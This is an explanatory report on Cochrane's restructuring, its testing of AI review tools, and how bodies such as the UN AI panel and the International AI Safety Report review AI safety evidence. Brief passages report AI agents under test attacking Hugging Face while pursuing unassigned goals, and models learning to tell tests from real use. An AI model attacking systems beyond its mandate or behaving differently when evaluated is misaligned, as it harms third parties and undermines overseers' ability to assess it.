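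Members also said repeatedly that volunteers join Cochrane because they are interested in a particular disease or method. A stroke doctor has little reason to stay in a unit that reviews stroke one month and school meals the next. Largely for this reason, Cochrane added Thematic Groups to the model and expected many Review Groups to become Thematic Groups. It also promised not to disturb groups outside the UK that had stable funding.

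After 18 months of the new arrangements, Cochrane moved further away from its original plan. Karla Soares-Weiser, then its editor in chief, said Review Groups with continuing funding should remain "a vital part" of the system. She said the changes had proved more complicated than the plan assumed, and that the groups' expertise and support for authors were crucial.

Money probably mattered as much as expertise. Cochrane had just lost groups that supplied a third of its reviews, and the Evidence Synthesis Units had not started. Closing more groups, which other institutions were paying for, would have cut output again. If a group in Canada or Australia closed, its funder would not have to give the same money to one of Cochrane's new units.

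### Why Cochrane published fewer reviews

The closures probably do not explain the whole fall in output, from 410 reviews and updates in 2023 to 280 in 2024. The closed groups had once supplied about a third of the total, but they closed in March 2023, and output rose that year.

The number of reviews was most likely high in 2023 because groups facing closure hurried to submit whatever they could finish. Cochrane told authors that the closures had left the Central Editorial Service with a high number of submissions. The average for 2023 and 2024 was 345 reviews a year, almost the same as the 343 in 2022, so part of the fall in 2024 probably just offset the unusually high number in 2023.

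The drop in new submissions, from 645 to 468, is more worrying. The rush before the closures may have inflated the earlier figure, but 468 is low in any case. The service's 451 decisions in 2024 led to 385 publications, 280 of them reviews or updates, and at that rate 468 submissions would produce only about 290 a year.

Cochrane blames the fall mainly on the new central service's workload, which would make the reorganisation the immediate cause. But some of that work came from groups that had closed. Even if Cochrane had kept its old structure, those groups' authors would have lost their editors, and someone else would have had to take on their drafts. The central service probably made the closures less disruptive for these authors.

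The service also took over editing from the groups that still had funding, of which there were about 33 in March 2023, although NIHR's decision did not require this. Cochrane might have avoided some of the delay by letting these groups keep editing until the backlog had cleared. Instead, it planned to centralise all editing by the end of March 2024, and the service has handled every new submission since May 2024. The whole reform was supposed to take two to four years, but the UK groups lost their funding 13 months after the board approved it.

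The funding cut clearly led to the loss of jobs, the Oxford centre and help for authors in 19 fields. It probably also caused much of the fall in submissions, since the closed groups would otherwise have gone on recruiting authors. The reorganisation probably made the delays of 2024 worse, but there is no good way to tell by how much, because Cochrane doesn't report how many of the waiting submissions came from closed groups. If it published that number, along with separate waiting times for those submissions and the rest, outsiders could judge much better whether it had moved too fast.

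Other causes may have contributed. Cochrane's leaders admitted in 2021 that its methods had grown more complex, and some authors may have preferred journals that were easier to publish in.

The reorganisation also moved much of the cost of editing from the groups' funders to the charity. It spent an extra £254,000 on the central service in 2024 to clear the backlog, and since 2025 it has treated the larger service as a permanent cost. This is far less than the £4.2 million from NIHR, but the NIHR grants also paid for people who helped authors before they submitted, which the central service does not do.

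By June 2026 there was still no audited figure to show whether output had recovered.

### Is central editing better?

The case for independent editing is strong. Under the old model, a group could spend two years helping a team with its review and then have to decide whether the review was good enough. An editor who has helped a team may find it hard to reject its review, especially if a fellow editor is among the authors. In early 2019, about half of the reviews had an editor as an author. A central editor who has never worked with the team has less reason to be lenient.

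The case on quality is less clear. Kleijnen and colleagues reported that 5% of the NIHR-funded reviews that had passed the old system's main check, approval by a group's co-ordinating editor, still needed major changes to meet Cochrane's standards. But 5% is a small share, and Cochrane's central editors found the problems by screening reviews before publication. They could have extended that screening to every review and left the rest of the editing with the groups. This would not have helped with slow or overloaded groups, but a single central queue can also become overloaded, and then every author has to wait.

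Some critics think Cochrane has lost its original character as well as efficiency. Nancy Santesso, one of the four board members who resigned over Gøtzsche's expulsion, told *Nature* that the centralised organisation was no longer the Cochrane its members had known. *An open letter to the Cochrane Board* (February 2024), published on the blog Trust the Evidence, accused Cochrane of departing from its founding principles. The blog's editors also suspected that Cochrane would replace full reviews with poor, hurried ones.

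The critics are right that professional reviewers who answer a funder's questions have little to do with what the founders called "the enthusiasm of individuals". But the founders also promised to keep reviews up to date, and volunteers had largely failed to do that. Paid reviewers are likely to be more reliable, as long as their funding continues. Alfirević, despite losing his own group, thought an organisation of Cochrane's size would inevitably become more corporate and academics would hate being told what to do.

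The loss of expertise worries me more than the extra bureaucracy. Cochrane can still ask specialists to referee a review, but they see it only after its authors have chosen the question and the outcomes. Review Groups could advise authors at the start, when mistakes are easy to correct. Authors can still get early advice as well as an independent decision if a Review Group or Thematic Group survives in their field, which is better than the old arrangement. If the group has closed without a replacement, they get only the independent decision.

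### The plan for a centre in Manchester

Cochrane's leaders met in Lisbon in October 2025 and concluded that the UK needed more people able to produce evidence syntheses. Jan Clarkson and Anne Marie Glenny of the Cochrane Oral Health Group then began applying to set up a new UK centre at the University of Manchester, where their group is based. They presented their plans to the Governing Board when it met in Manchester in April 2026.

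The centre would be a Geographic Group, like the one that closed in Oxford. Its training could help rebuild the supply of British authors, but the centre would not by itself replace the specialist staff of the 19 closed groups. Cochrane's account of the April meeting gives no opening date or source of funding for the centre.

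## How is AI changing Cochrane's work and finances?

The reorganisation left Cochrane's editors with a backlog, and many of its review authors had always been short of time. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do some of the slowest work in a review. When Cochrane asked its community in 2025 to choose three priorities, 201 of the 526 respondents chose AI and digital tools, more than chose any other option. But other organisations can use the same models to produce their own reviews, and a doctor can get an answer from an AI assistant without opening the Cochrane Library. That November, Cochrane's treasurer put AI at the top of his list of financial challenges.

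### What language models can do in a review

A medical review typically takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*, and screening takes more of that time than any other step. Two or three people may have to go through tens of thousands of titles and abstracts. Some review software already puts the records most likely to be relevant first. A language model can also decide whether each study meets the review's criteria, copy numbers out of the full reports, and fill in a risk-of-bias checklist.

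Models are less useful for the formal search. Cochrane refers its authors to guidance called RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis). Under this guidance, AI agents, which plan and run their own searches, are suitable only for an early look at the literature. An agent finds only what is in the databases it can access, and a person has to guide it at each stage.

The evidence is strongest for screening. *Large Language Model-Assisted Systematic Review* checked three models against data from Cochrane reviews. The best of them, GPT-4o, did well at screening abstracts, but its accuracy in judging bias varied by type of bias. Good screening results can still mislead if the test set differs from a real search. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues tried six models on 23 Cochrane reviews, starting with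 a balanced set of relevant and irrelevant records, whereas real searches return mostly irrelevant ones. A model that wrongly keeps 5% of irrelevant records would keep 20 from a set containing 400 of them, but 500 from a search that returned 10,000.

### The otto-SR test

The most ambitious test so far is *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint by Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and his colleagues. They built a system called otto-SR that screens articles, extracts data and assesses bias, and compared it with graduate-level researchers on screening and extraction.

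The screening test used 32,357 records from five published reviews. Otto-SR found 96.7% of the eligible studies, and the human researchers found 81.7%. Both correctly rejected about 98% of the ineligible records. At those rates, if a search returned 5,000 records, 50 of them eligible, otto-SR would miss about two eligible studies and the human researchers about nine. Each would also keep roughly 100 ineligible records.

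Otto-SR also extracted data more accurately, with 93.1% of 4,495 data points correct against 79.7% for the researchers. Its judgements of bias agreed closely with the reference answers for randomised trials (0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but less closely for studies of diagnostic tests (0.74).

The human scores look low, and more experienced reviewers might have done better. The screening test can't show whether they would have, because its answer key was the original reviewers' decisions.

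The team then used otto-SR to redo and update the main analysis in all twelve Cochrane reviews from one issue, which meant screening 146,276 records. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, although some of the extra ones may have appeared after the original searches. The median number of studies it wrongly excluded per review was zero, and the published spread is consistent with nine reviews having no such error and three having at least one. After two people had checked every discrepancy, the results became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

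So a quarter of these reviews changed on a point that many readers treat as decisive. This is a good reason to update reviews more often, but it doesn't show that otto-SR could have updated them alone, because people had verified the data behind those results.

In the first version of the preprint, Cao and colleagues (2025) said the whole exercise took two days and replaced about 12 work-years. Their revised abstract drops both figures, and it is unclear whether the two days included the human checks. In comments on the first version, reposted by the librarian Gary Price, Justin Clark of Bond University objected that the system "only does two of the big tasks of a review". The later version added bias assessment, but people still had to choose the question, design the search and write up the results. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test, because the team had not released the tool to the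 public as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*.

Harasgama and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI tools for evidence synthesis and found a lack of studies that compared different AI approaches or tested them in ordinary use. Most of the tests above used models that are now out of date, and newer ones may well do better. But a reviewer can't assume that a new model extracts trial data accurately just because it is better in general.

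### Cochrane's rules for authors

Cochrane lets authors use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. It set out this position in a joint statement with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which also produce or support evidence syntheses. Cochrane (2026) has also added a heading to its reviews under which authors disclose any use of AI.

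RAISE turns the general rule into five categories, from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable for use". For example, the physiotherapist with a question about broken hips could have a chatbot draft her protocol, but she would have to check all of it. Before using a tool in the "requires validation within the review" category, she would have to measure its performance on her own review, perhaps by comparing its decisions with two people's on a sample of records.

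Validating an AI tool takes statistical skill and some of the time the tool was meant to save, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer. Participants in Cochrane's 2025 workshops asked the organization to recommend specific, validated tools for specific tasks, which would spare each team from running its own test.

### Testing AI inside real reviews

In 2026 Cochrane began CESAR (Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods), a study that could lead to such recommendations. Its leader is Gerald Gartlehner of Cochrane Austria, one of the four trustees who resigned over Gøtzsche's expulsion.

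*Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) tests software using a design that medical researchers used during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a single trial could test several treatments against one control group, drop those that failed and add new ones. Author teams updating 10 to 15 Cochrane reviews screen abstracts, screen full reports and extract data. For these tasks, the researchers compare the usual human method with a semi-automated one, in which people work with the software, and a fully automated one. They also run each automated task ten times in one day to see whether the software gives the same answer each time.

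The most useful part of Cochrane's new AI study may be its analysis of errors. Missing a tiny trial does little harm, but swapping the treatment and control groups of a large trial could reverse a review's conclusion. Gartlehner says in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that nobody had yet measured how often AI errors change a review's findings. His team will trace how errors affect the pooled estimate and the certainty rating.

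There was also no agreed standard for good enough performance, so the team had to set one. Gartlehner, in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, a talk at the US National Academy of Sciences, gave these limits:

| Measure | The study drops a tool if its result is | Or if even the favourable end of the 95% confidence interval is |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies found in screening | Below 80% | Below 95% |
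| Ineligible studies rejected (full reports only) | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Data found in extraction | Below 90% | Below 98% |
| Major errors in extraction | Above 3% | Above 2.5% |

The limits for finding studies and data are based on a survey of what review producers expect of AI, not on how well people do the same work. The researchers in the otto-SR test found 81.7% of eligible studies, so they would have passed the first screening limit and probably failed the second. Otto-SR might fail on extraction. If its 93.1% accuracy is comparable with the study's measure, the top of its confidence interval would be around 94%, well short of 98%. Cochrane could therefore reject a tool that makes fewer mistakes than its own authors. The human comparison group should at least show when that happens.

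The study is small, and the team chose the reviews for convenience, so it could easily miss a serious error that happens once in fifty reviews. It also covers only updates, which are easier than new reviews because the question and criteria already exist. In mid-September 2026, Cochrane still expected the study's first findings later that year.

### Who chose the tools, and who pays

Developers submitted 48 tools. Cochrane staff kept the 18 that were affordable, already available and relevant to screening or data extraction. They scored these and passed the nine highest-scoring to seven volunteers from the AI Methods Group, which Cochrane runs with its three partners. The volunteers removed two tools that had no public evaluation and ranked the other seven. Laser AI and Nested Knowledge ranked highest, and the remaining five went on a reserve list. Cochrane excluded tools that carry out a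 chain of tasks without human oversight.

The selectors relied on information from the developers and did not try the tools themselves. Many evaluations of AI tools have a similar weakness because they come from the tools' own makers. It matters less here because the study is meant to check the developers' claims, but a good tool may have been rejected because of a poor application. Laser AI scored 6 out of 10 for following RAISE, lower than five of the other shortlisted tools, including otto-SR at 7, though this was only one of several criteria. Cochrane had also hoped to favour open-source tools, but only one reached the final seven, and it could not extract data.

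Cochrane and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds health research, pay for the study. The developers don't pay for it, and Cochrane pays them a "minimum contribution" under contracts that cover data protection and intellectual property. In drug trials, by contrast, the maker usually pays for the test of its own product.

The study still has one awkward financial tie through Gartlehner, who also works for RTI International, an American research institute that bought shares in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He disclosed this in his talk and said he had no personal relationship with either developer. Cochrane asked all the developers about their funding and interests and considered whether any conflict should rule out a tool, but didn't mention RTI's shares in its account of the selection.

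Cochrane's rules for reviews of treatments bar anyone who works for a company with a financial interest in the topic. RTI is a non-profit institute and CESAR is not a review of a treatment, so that rule may not strictly apply, but the reason for it does. The limits set in advance and the random allocation of tools reduce the scope for bias, but Cochrane could easily have found a study leader whose employer did not own part of a product being tested.

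### What "Cochrane 2.0" means

Karla Soares-Weiser, Cochrane's chief executive, calls her wider programme Cochrane 2.0. She told members in November 2025 that Cochrane would use AI to work faster without becoming less trustworthy, give poorer countries more leadership, and diversify its funding. She promised simpler procedures and a first AI pilot in 2026.

AI tools for authors will not remove every delay. *What Cochrane means now* (Sarkar, 2026) reports that the median time from submission to publication fell from 11.9 months in January to 8.6 in July. Sarkar, who became editor in chief in March, wants to cut it to six. This wait begins after authors finish screening and extraction. If AI helps them submit more manuscripts, the Central Editorial Service could face a longer queue unless editing also speeds up. Sarkar plans earlier decisions and fewer rounds of revision, with AI supporting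 the editors' judgement.

### Why the treasurer put AI first

Nigel Jones, the treasurer, put AI first at the 2025 annual meeting but gave no reason on his slide. Four months earlier, in the 2024 accounts, Cochrane had named two main risks to its publishing income: an early end to the Wiley contract and the move to open access. The trustees expected AI to change how people produce reviews but did not mention it as a threat to sales.

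Jones is most likely concerned about subscriptions. If hospital staff ask an AI assistant instead of opening the Library, their hospital has less reason to keep subscribing. A 10% fall in royalties would cost Cochrane about £700,000 a year, more than it earned in 2024 from its software, courses and similar products.

This is an inference, and the published figures don't yet confirm it. Licence sales rose by only 1% in 2024, but nothing in the accounts attributes the weak growth to AI. Jones may also have been thinking of the cost of new technology, or of competition from faster reviews.

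Wiley's licences to AI companies could make up part of any loss. *R&D World* reports that more than 40% of American physicians use OpenEvidence, one of the assistants with a licence to Cochrane's reviews. Under Wiley's deal with Abridge, another assistant, doctors see short summaries with citations, and Wiley's subscribers can open the full text, according to *Wiley and Abridge Partner to Bring the Evidence that Informs Clinical Guidelines*. Access to the full text remains a reason to subscribe, but a doctor who is satisfied with the summary won't need it. The companies announced no price, so outsiders can't tell whether the licence fees would make up for lost subscriptions.

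In April 2026 the Governing Board decided to look for new trustees with experience of AI, commerce, intellectual property and publishing. This suggests the board may see AI as a business problem as well as a scientific one.

### Sharing data through a Wellcome-backed network

Cochrane is also helping to lead the Evidence Synthesis Infrastructure Collaborative (ESIC), which grew out of discussions at a 2024 conference in Prague and has support from Wellcome. Its members want organisations around the world to create, share and reuse the data behind their reviews. Three teams reviewing related questions may now each copy the same numbers from the same trial report. With a shared store, one team could extract and check the numbers, and the other teams or their AI tools could reuse them.

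This could save volunteers a lot of work, but it also carries risks for Cochrane. Openly shared data might help competitors produce reviews, and it might weaken the case for subscribing to Cochrane. An error in the store could spread to every review that used the faulty data. Cochrane might also lose some control over methods if several organisations had to agree on them.

According to Cochrane, its board discussed in April 2026 how far to join ESIC's next steps and agreed that "Cochrane's uniqueness and independence must be protected". It did not say what the threat was. One possibility is dependence on Wellcome, which also helps to pay for CESAR. Cochrane's 2025 survey asked respondents whether Wellcome would class their region as low- or middle-income. Wellcome sells no drugs, and there is no sign that it has tried to influence a review. But NIHR didn't need to influence reviews to do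 Cochrane serious damage, because it could stop paying.

### Will cheap reviews make Cochrane less necessary?

Some of the organisations that pay for reviews already want them faster. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which commissions reviews for American health care, is offering a $5.35 million prize for an AI-based way to gather and analyse clinical evidence. TechTarget's *AHRQ launches $8M health AI competition* quotes the agency's hope that decision-makers could get a specific analysis "within hours". If that works, a health ministry might not wait two years for Cochrane's volunteers to finish a review. Cochrane is especially vulnerable where its reviews are old, because a careful automated update from last week could easily be more useful than a Cochrane review whose last search for studies was in 2014.

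Sarkar argues the opposite, that a flood of unverified "AI slop" makes trusted, independent evidence more necessary than ever. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but Cochrane's history partly supports her. The Tamiflu reviewers went wrong at first because Roche had not published most of its trials, and a model that read every published article would have made the same mistake. In the Alzheimer's dispute, both sides could see the trials but disagreed about which drugs to pool and how much benefit matters. Faster data extraction would not have settled either question. Cheap reviews could also leave readers with ten conflicting answers where they now have two, and someone would have to work out which team chose its trials fairly.

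The two arguments are about different parts of the work. AI is likely to make screening and extraction cheap, and Cochrane will gain little by keeping those tasks for volunteers. Judgements about what to ask, which trials to trust and what the result means will probably stay valuable for longer, and so will the rules on who may make them.

But readers can value that checking without paying for it. If AI assistants give away Cochrane's conclusions and hospitals cancel their subscriptions, Cochrane could lose income even as it becomes more useful. To avoid that, it would need AI companies to pay properly for the reviews they use, or public funders to pay for the checking directly.

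## Who reviews the evidence on AI safety today, and who pays them?

No organisation does for AI safety research what Cochrane does for research on health care, but two international efforts come close. The International AI Safety Report is a yearly summary of the evidence on advanced AI and its risks. Governments asked for it at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) has 40 experts, whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. The frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have their own organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Its members pay for the reports it publishes on safety practices.

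### Testing a model and reviewing the research

Reviewing research is different from testing AI models, although both can inform the same decision. Testing a model produces new data, as a drug trial does. For example, a tester might record what the model does when asked to break into a practice computer network. A reviewer gathers the tests that other people have run and judges what they show together.

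Testers and reviewers need different things from developers. A tester needs access to the model, often before its release and with some safeguards switched off, and usually only the developer can provide that. A reviewer needs reports of all the tests, including those the developer would rather not publish, just as the Tamiflu reviewers needed reports of all the trials from Roche.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mainly tests models, under voluntary agreements with developers. It is part of the British government's technology department, so taxpayers fund it. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of evaluations and is closer to a summary of AISI's own tests than to a review of everyone's. AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million research fund whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Their support doesn't pay for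 tests of their models, but it gives AISI a financial link to companies it examines.

METR, an American non-profit, also tests AI systems and is best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete. It is funded by donations and says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Access can come with conditions. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text. METR said this requirement did not apply to its other published reports.

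The break-in at Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, shows how the two kinds of work complement each other. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the platform. METR examined the evidence of the agents' behaviour directly and published its findings in August. On 21 September the UN panel, whose job was to tell governments what the evidence meant, issued a short report on the incident, the first of its "thematic briefs". The brief describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. METR had given the same figures.

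### Who pays, who writes and who sees the drafts

The table compares the two international bodies with the Forum as of October 2026:

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The UK government commissioned it and provides most of its support staff | The UN, with contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Its member companies |
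| Who hosts the staff | AISI and Mila, a research institute in Montreal | The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, with help from other UN bodies | The Forum itself |
| Who chooses the authors | The UK government chose the chair, Yoshua Bengio, who leads the writers | The General Assembly, from a list by the Secretary-General | The Forum, which works with experts from its members |
| Conflict rules | Its statement on independence gives none | Members must disclose their interests to the UN | None that could keep developers out, since they are its members |
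| Governments' role in drafts | Their nominees comment, but the writers decide | They can give their views at meetings, but do not approve the text | No formal role |
| Developers' role in drafts | They comment, but the writers decide | No formal role, but some panel members work for technology companies | They help to shape the reports |
| How often it publishes | Yearly, with shorter updates in between | Yearly, with thematic briefs in between | No fixed schedule |

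The International AI Safety Report depends heavily on the British government. The 2026 edition lists 14 people in its secretariat, nine at AISI and five at Mila, which Bengio founded (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). A single government decision could therefore remove most of the secretariat, much as NIHR's decision closed 19 of Cochrane's groups. AISI also has a stake in the report's contents because it runs tests of the kind the report summarises, but its staff provide operational support and do not write the report.

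The UN panel has more donors, but its rules on money are looser than Cochrane's. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for staff support within the UN's existing resources. It also encourages voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and the private sector, as long as the contributions are public. The resolution does not bar AI companies from contributing. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) names three governments and one private donor, the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder. The secretariat says the panel could not have done its work without these donors.

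The rules on membership are also looser. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep their disclosures current. The resolution excludes UN system employees but not AI company employees. Oweke reports in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. One is Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind. Cochrane would not let people review their employers' products.

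The International AI Safety Report does better on this point. None of its 33 listed writers gives a frontier developer as an employer. But a list of employers doesn't show past jobs, consulting fees or shares, all of which Cochrane asks about.

Developers can still comment on the draft. The 2026 edition names 18 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cochrane would bar a drug company's employee from refereeing a review of the company's drug. There is still a good argument for asking developers, because they can correct mistakes about systems that outsiders have never seen. Governments comment too, through an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's role as "technical feedback only" and say the writers had full discretion over the content.

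The Frontier Model Forum gives developers far more control. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its staff and experts from the member companies write about topics such as how to test models for dangerous abilities. The companies know more than anyone about how they run those tests, so the Forum's reports can be a good source on current practice. But the same companies pay for the reports and would bear the cost of stricter tests, which makes the reports a weak source on whether current practice is good enough.

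### How much of a systematic review do they do?

None of the three follows all the steps of a Cochrane review. The International AI Safety Report's account of its process describes who wrote and commented on the drafts, but mentions no protocol or systematic search.

The 2026 edition has 1,451 references in 220 pages, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a list of references can't show what the writers missed or left out. They do discuss the limits of the evidence, warning for instance that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a test may fail to reveal a dangerous ability. This is a useful judgement about a whole body of research, but a Cochrane author would also have to say which tests had the problem and how far to discount each one.

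The International AI Safety Report does best at staying up to date. Its first two editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, and it issues "Key Updates" between editions, while most Cochrane reviews have never been updated. However, the second edition narrowed its scope to emerging risks and dropped several topics from the first, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. For those topics, readers must rely on the 2025 edition or turn to the UN panel.

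The UN panel had much less time. It first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report has 386 numbered references, but at least six works appear twice. Two other entries give different authors and titles for the same web address, so at least one must be wrong. These errors are small, but they suggest that nobody checked the list carefully.

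The panel plans to publish more thematic briefs before its next annual report in May 2027. Oweke warns that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The first brief also relies mainly on one incident, a break-in. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's description of it as "a documented example" of agents pursuing a goal that their developers had not given them. Like a doctor's report of a single patient, the incident shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

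In fairness, both bodies have a much broader task than a Cochrane team. A single edition of the International AI Safety Report covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, jobs and much else, and nobody could appraise every study on all of them within a year. The Forum mostly compares and develops its members' methods and doesn't try to collect all the research on a question.

The two international bodies also overlap. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel. Both reports call policymakers' main difficulty an "evidence dilemma". So when the two agree, a government should not treat them as two fully independent opinions. Bengio also co-leads LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer ways to build AI. Cochrane would ask him to declare this role, even though it isn't a commercial interest.

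### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

The most detailed criticism of the UN panel appeared a week after its first report. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the panel asks readers to trust it without giving them the means to check, though they said they had no evidence that anyone had captured it. The panel named its donors but not the amounts, the conditions or the split between money and in-kind support, and it published no declarations of members' interests. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

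The critics disclosed ties of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

#### Governments and UN officials

Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments could filter what the panel writes. They pointed to the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. The AI panel's scientists have more freedom than climate scientists do there. Their findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the panel's *FAQ*. Under the founding resolution, governments can hear from the co-chairs and give their views up to twice a year, but they do not vote on the text.

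The panel's separation from UN officials is less clear. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments did not want to entrust the secretariat to the UN's technology office. That office now coordinates it anyway. Three drafting staff from the United Nations University answer to the panel on content, which is a partial safeguard. But the secretariat that supports the scientists also includes people responsible for raising money from donors.

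When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. All members have promised not to take instructions from any government, but outsiders can't easily check whether they keep that promise, especially when a member's job at home depends on the state.

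#### Evidence and disagreement

Another objection, from Tucker and colleagues, is that the panel relies heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. One of their examples is the estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every few months. This example is weaker than it looks, because METR, the best-known source of such estimates, is not a developer. Still, METR needs developers' cooperation for some of its work, and the panel should have explained how it allowed for such ties.

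The critics also accuse the panel of smoothing over disagreement. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs it with Bengio, had said that the panel required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). She presented this as caution, and it does protect the report from any one member's enthusiasms. But the panel describes its mandate as documenting disagreements as well as consensus, and governments may most need to know what the experts disagree about.

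Members have been more open about uncertainty in person. At an event in New York on 21 September, a reporter asked Barral about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone, and she said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". As a Google DeepMind executive, Barral has an obvious interest in playing down such warnings, which is a reason to examine her argument more carefully but doesn't make her wrong. Ressa, who works for no AI company, also called for a more nuanced debate, and Bengio stressed the difference between what scientists know and what they can only plausibly extrapolate, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

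#### The donors' other investments

Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The panel's safeguard against conflicts of interest is disclosure to the UN, but its July report contained no declarations from individual members, so readers had to learn about these ties from a newspaper. The ties do not show that a donor changed the report. It is also unclear how a donor would want to change it, since someone who funds both an AI company and safety research might want the risks to look smaller or larger.

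## What should an independent AI safety review body copy from Cochrane, and what should it change?

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for a body that would review AI safety research the way Cochrane reviews health care research. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 come close, but each has a different purpose. Most of the recommendations below are therefore inferences from Cochrane's record, and nobody has tried them on AI.

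### Proposals that come close

Parker (2025), in *Do we need a ‘What Works Centre’ for public sector AI?*, wants Britain to set up a centre to build and review evidence on AI tools in public services. For example, it could examine whether an AI tool catches more fraud than older methods. She focuses on whether such tools work and give value for money, not on whether the most capable models are dangerous.

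*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent foundation that would ask AI developers who has the power to stop their work, then publish its judgement of their answers. The foundation would not test models or review research.

Most of the recent interest is in testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) discusses licensed bodies that would check AI systems against set requirements. In September 2026, California passed a voluntary scheme for recognising such bodies, and Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2028. These audits would give a review body more evidence, but they would not replace its work of assessing that evidence.

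Other projects deal with published research. The Alignment Journal referees papers on how to make advanced AI systems follow human values. It judges one paper at a time and declines "surveys without deep synthesis". It planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. The Unjournal organises evaluations of research in economics and policy. It was considering a faster, lighter track for AI governance research, according to its *Team Discussion* (2026).

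The closest idea in method comes from the preprint *Living systematic reviews ensure evidence stays current*. It suggests that each research field set up a hub for living systematic reviews, which authors keep updating as new studies appear. The proposal isn't specific to AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* describes the nearest thing AI has to a living review, a database of 831 ways to reduce risk taken from 13 frameworks. The database usefully sorts these measures into categories, but it doesn't show which of them work.

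Researchers already write systematic reviews of AI safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) draws on mostly peer-reviewed papers to map the risks and remedies they discuss. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) covers 373 studies on evaluating language models and their safety. But no organisation sets common methods for such reviews or makes sure they are updated.

### Who should pay?

Cochrane's ban on money from drug and device companies is its easiest rule to copy. Frontier developers would have the same interest in favourable findings, and they could stop donating after an unfavourable one. Replying to a reader of *An alignment journal coming soon*, one of the journal's organisers said that the risk of bias from developers' money would outweigh its benefits.

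The way Cochrane replaced company money would be harder to copy. Hospitals subscribe to the Cochrane Library because their doctors use it at work. AI safety reviews would have far fewer regular readers, and governments and journalists would need immediate, free access to them. The body would therefore have to rely on grants, and it would need more than one funder to avoid the danger Cochrane faced when 19 of its groups closed after NIHR withdrew its funding.

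A government can also keep funding a body but change what it wants the body to do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the mandate of the UK AI Security Institute shifted twice in 15 months, towards national security and away from bias, discrimination and other social harms. A review body that depended on the same government might have had to drop those topics too.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a way to use developers' money without giving developers control. A law would make companies pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the people who test their systems. American public companies already pay a compulsory fee to support the board that oversees their auditors. The Health Effects Institute, another precedent, studies air pollution with money from both the US environmental regulator and vehicle makers, but keeps its sponsors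 away from the committees that evaluate its projects.

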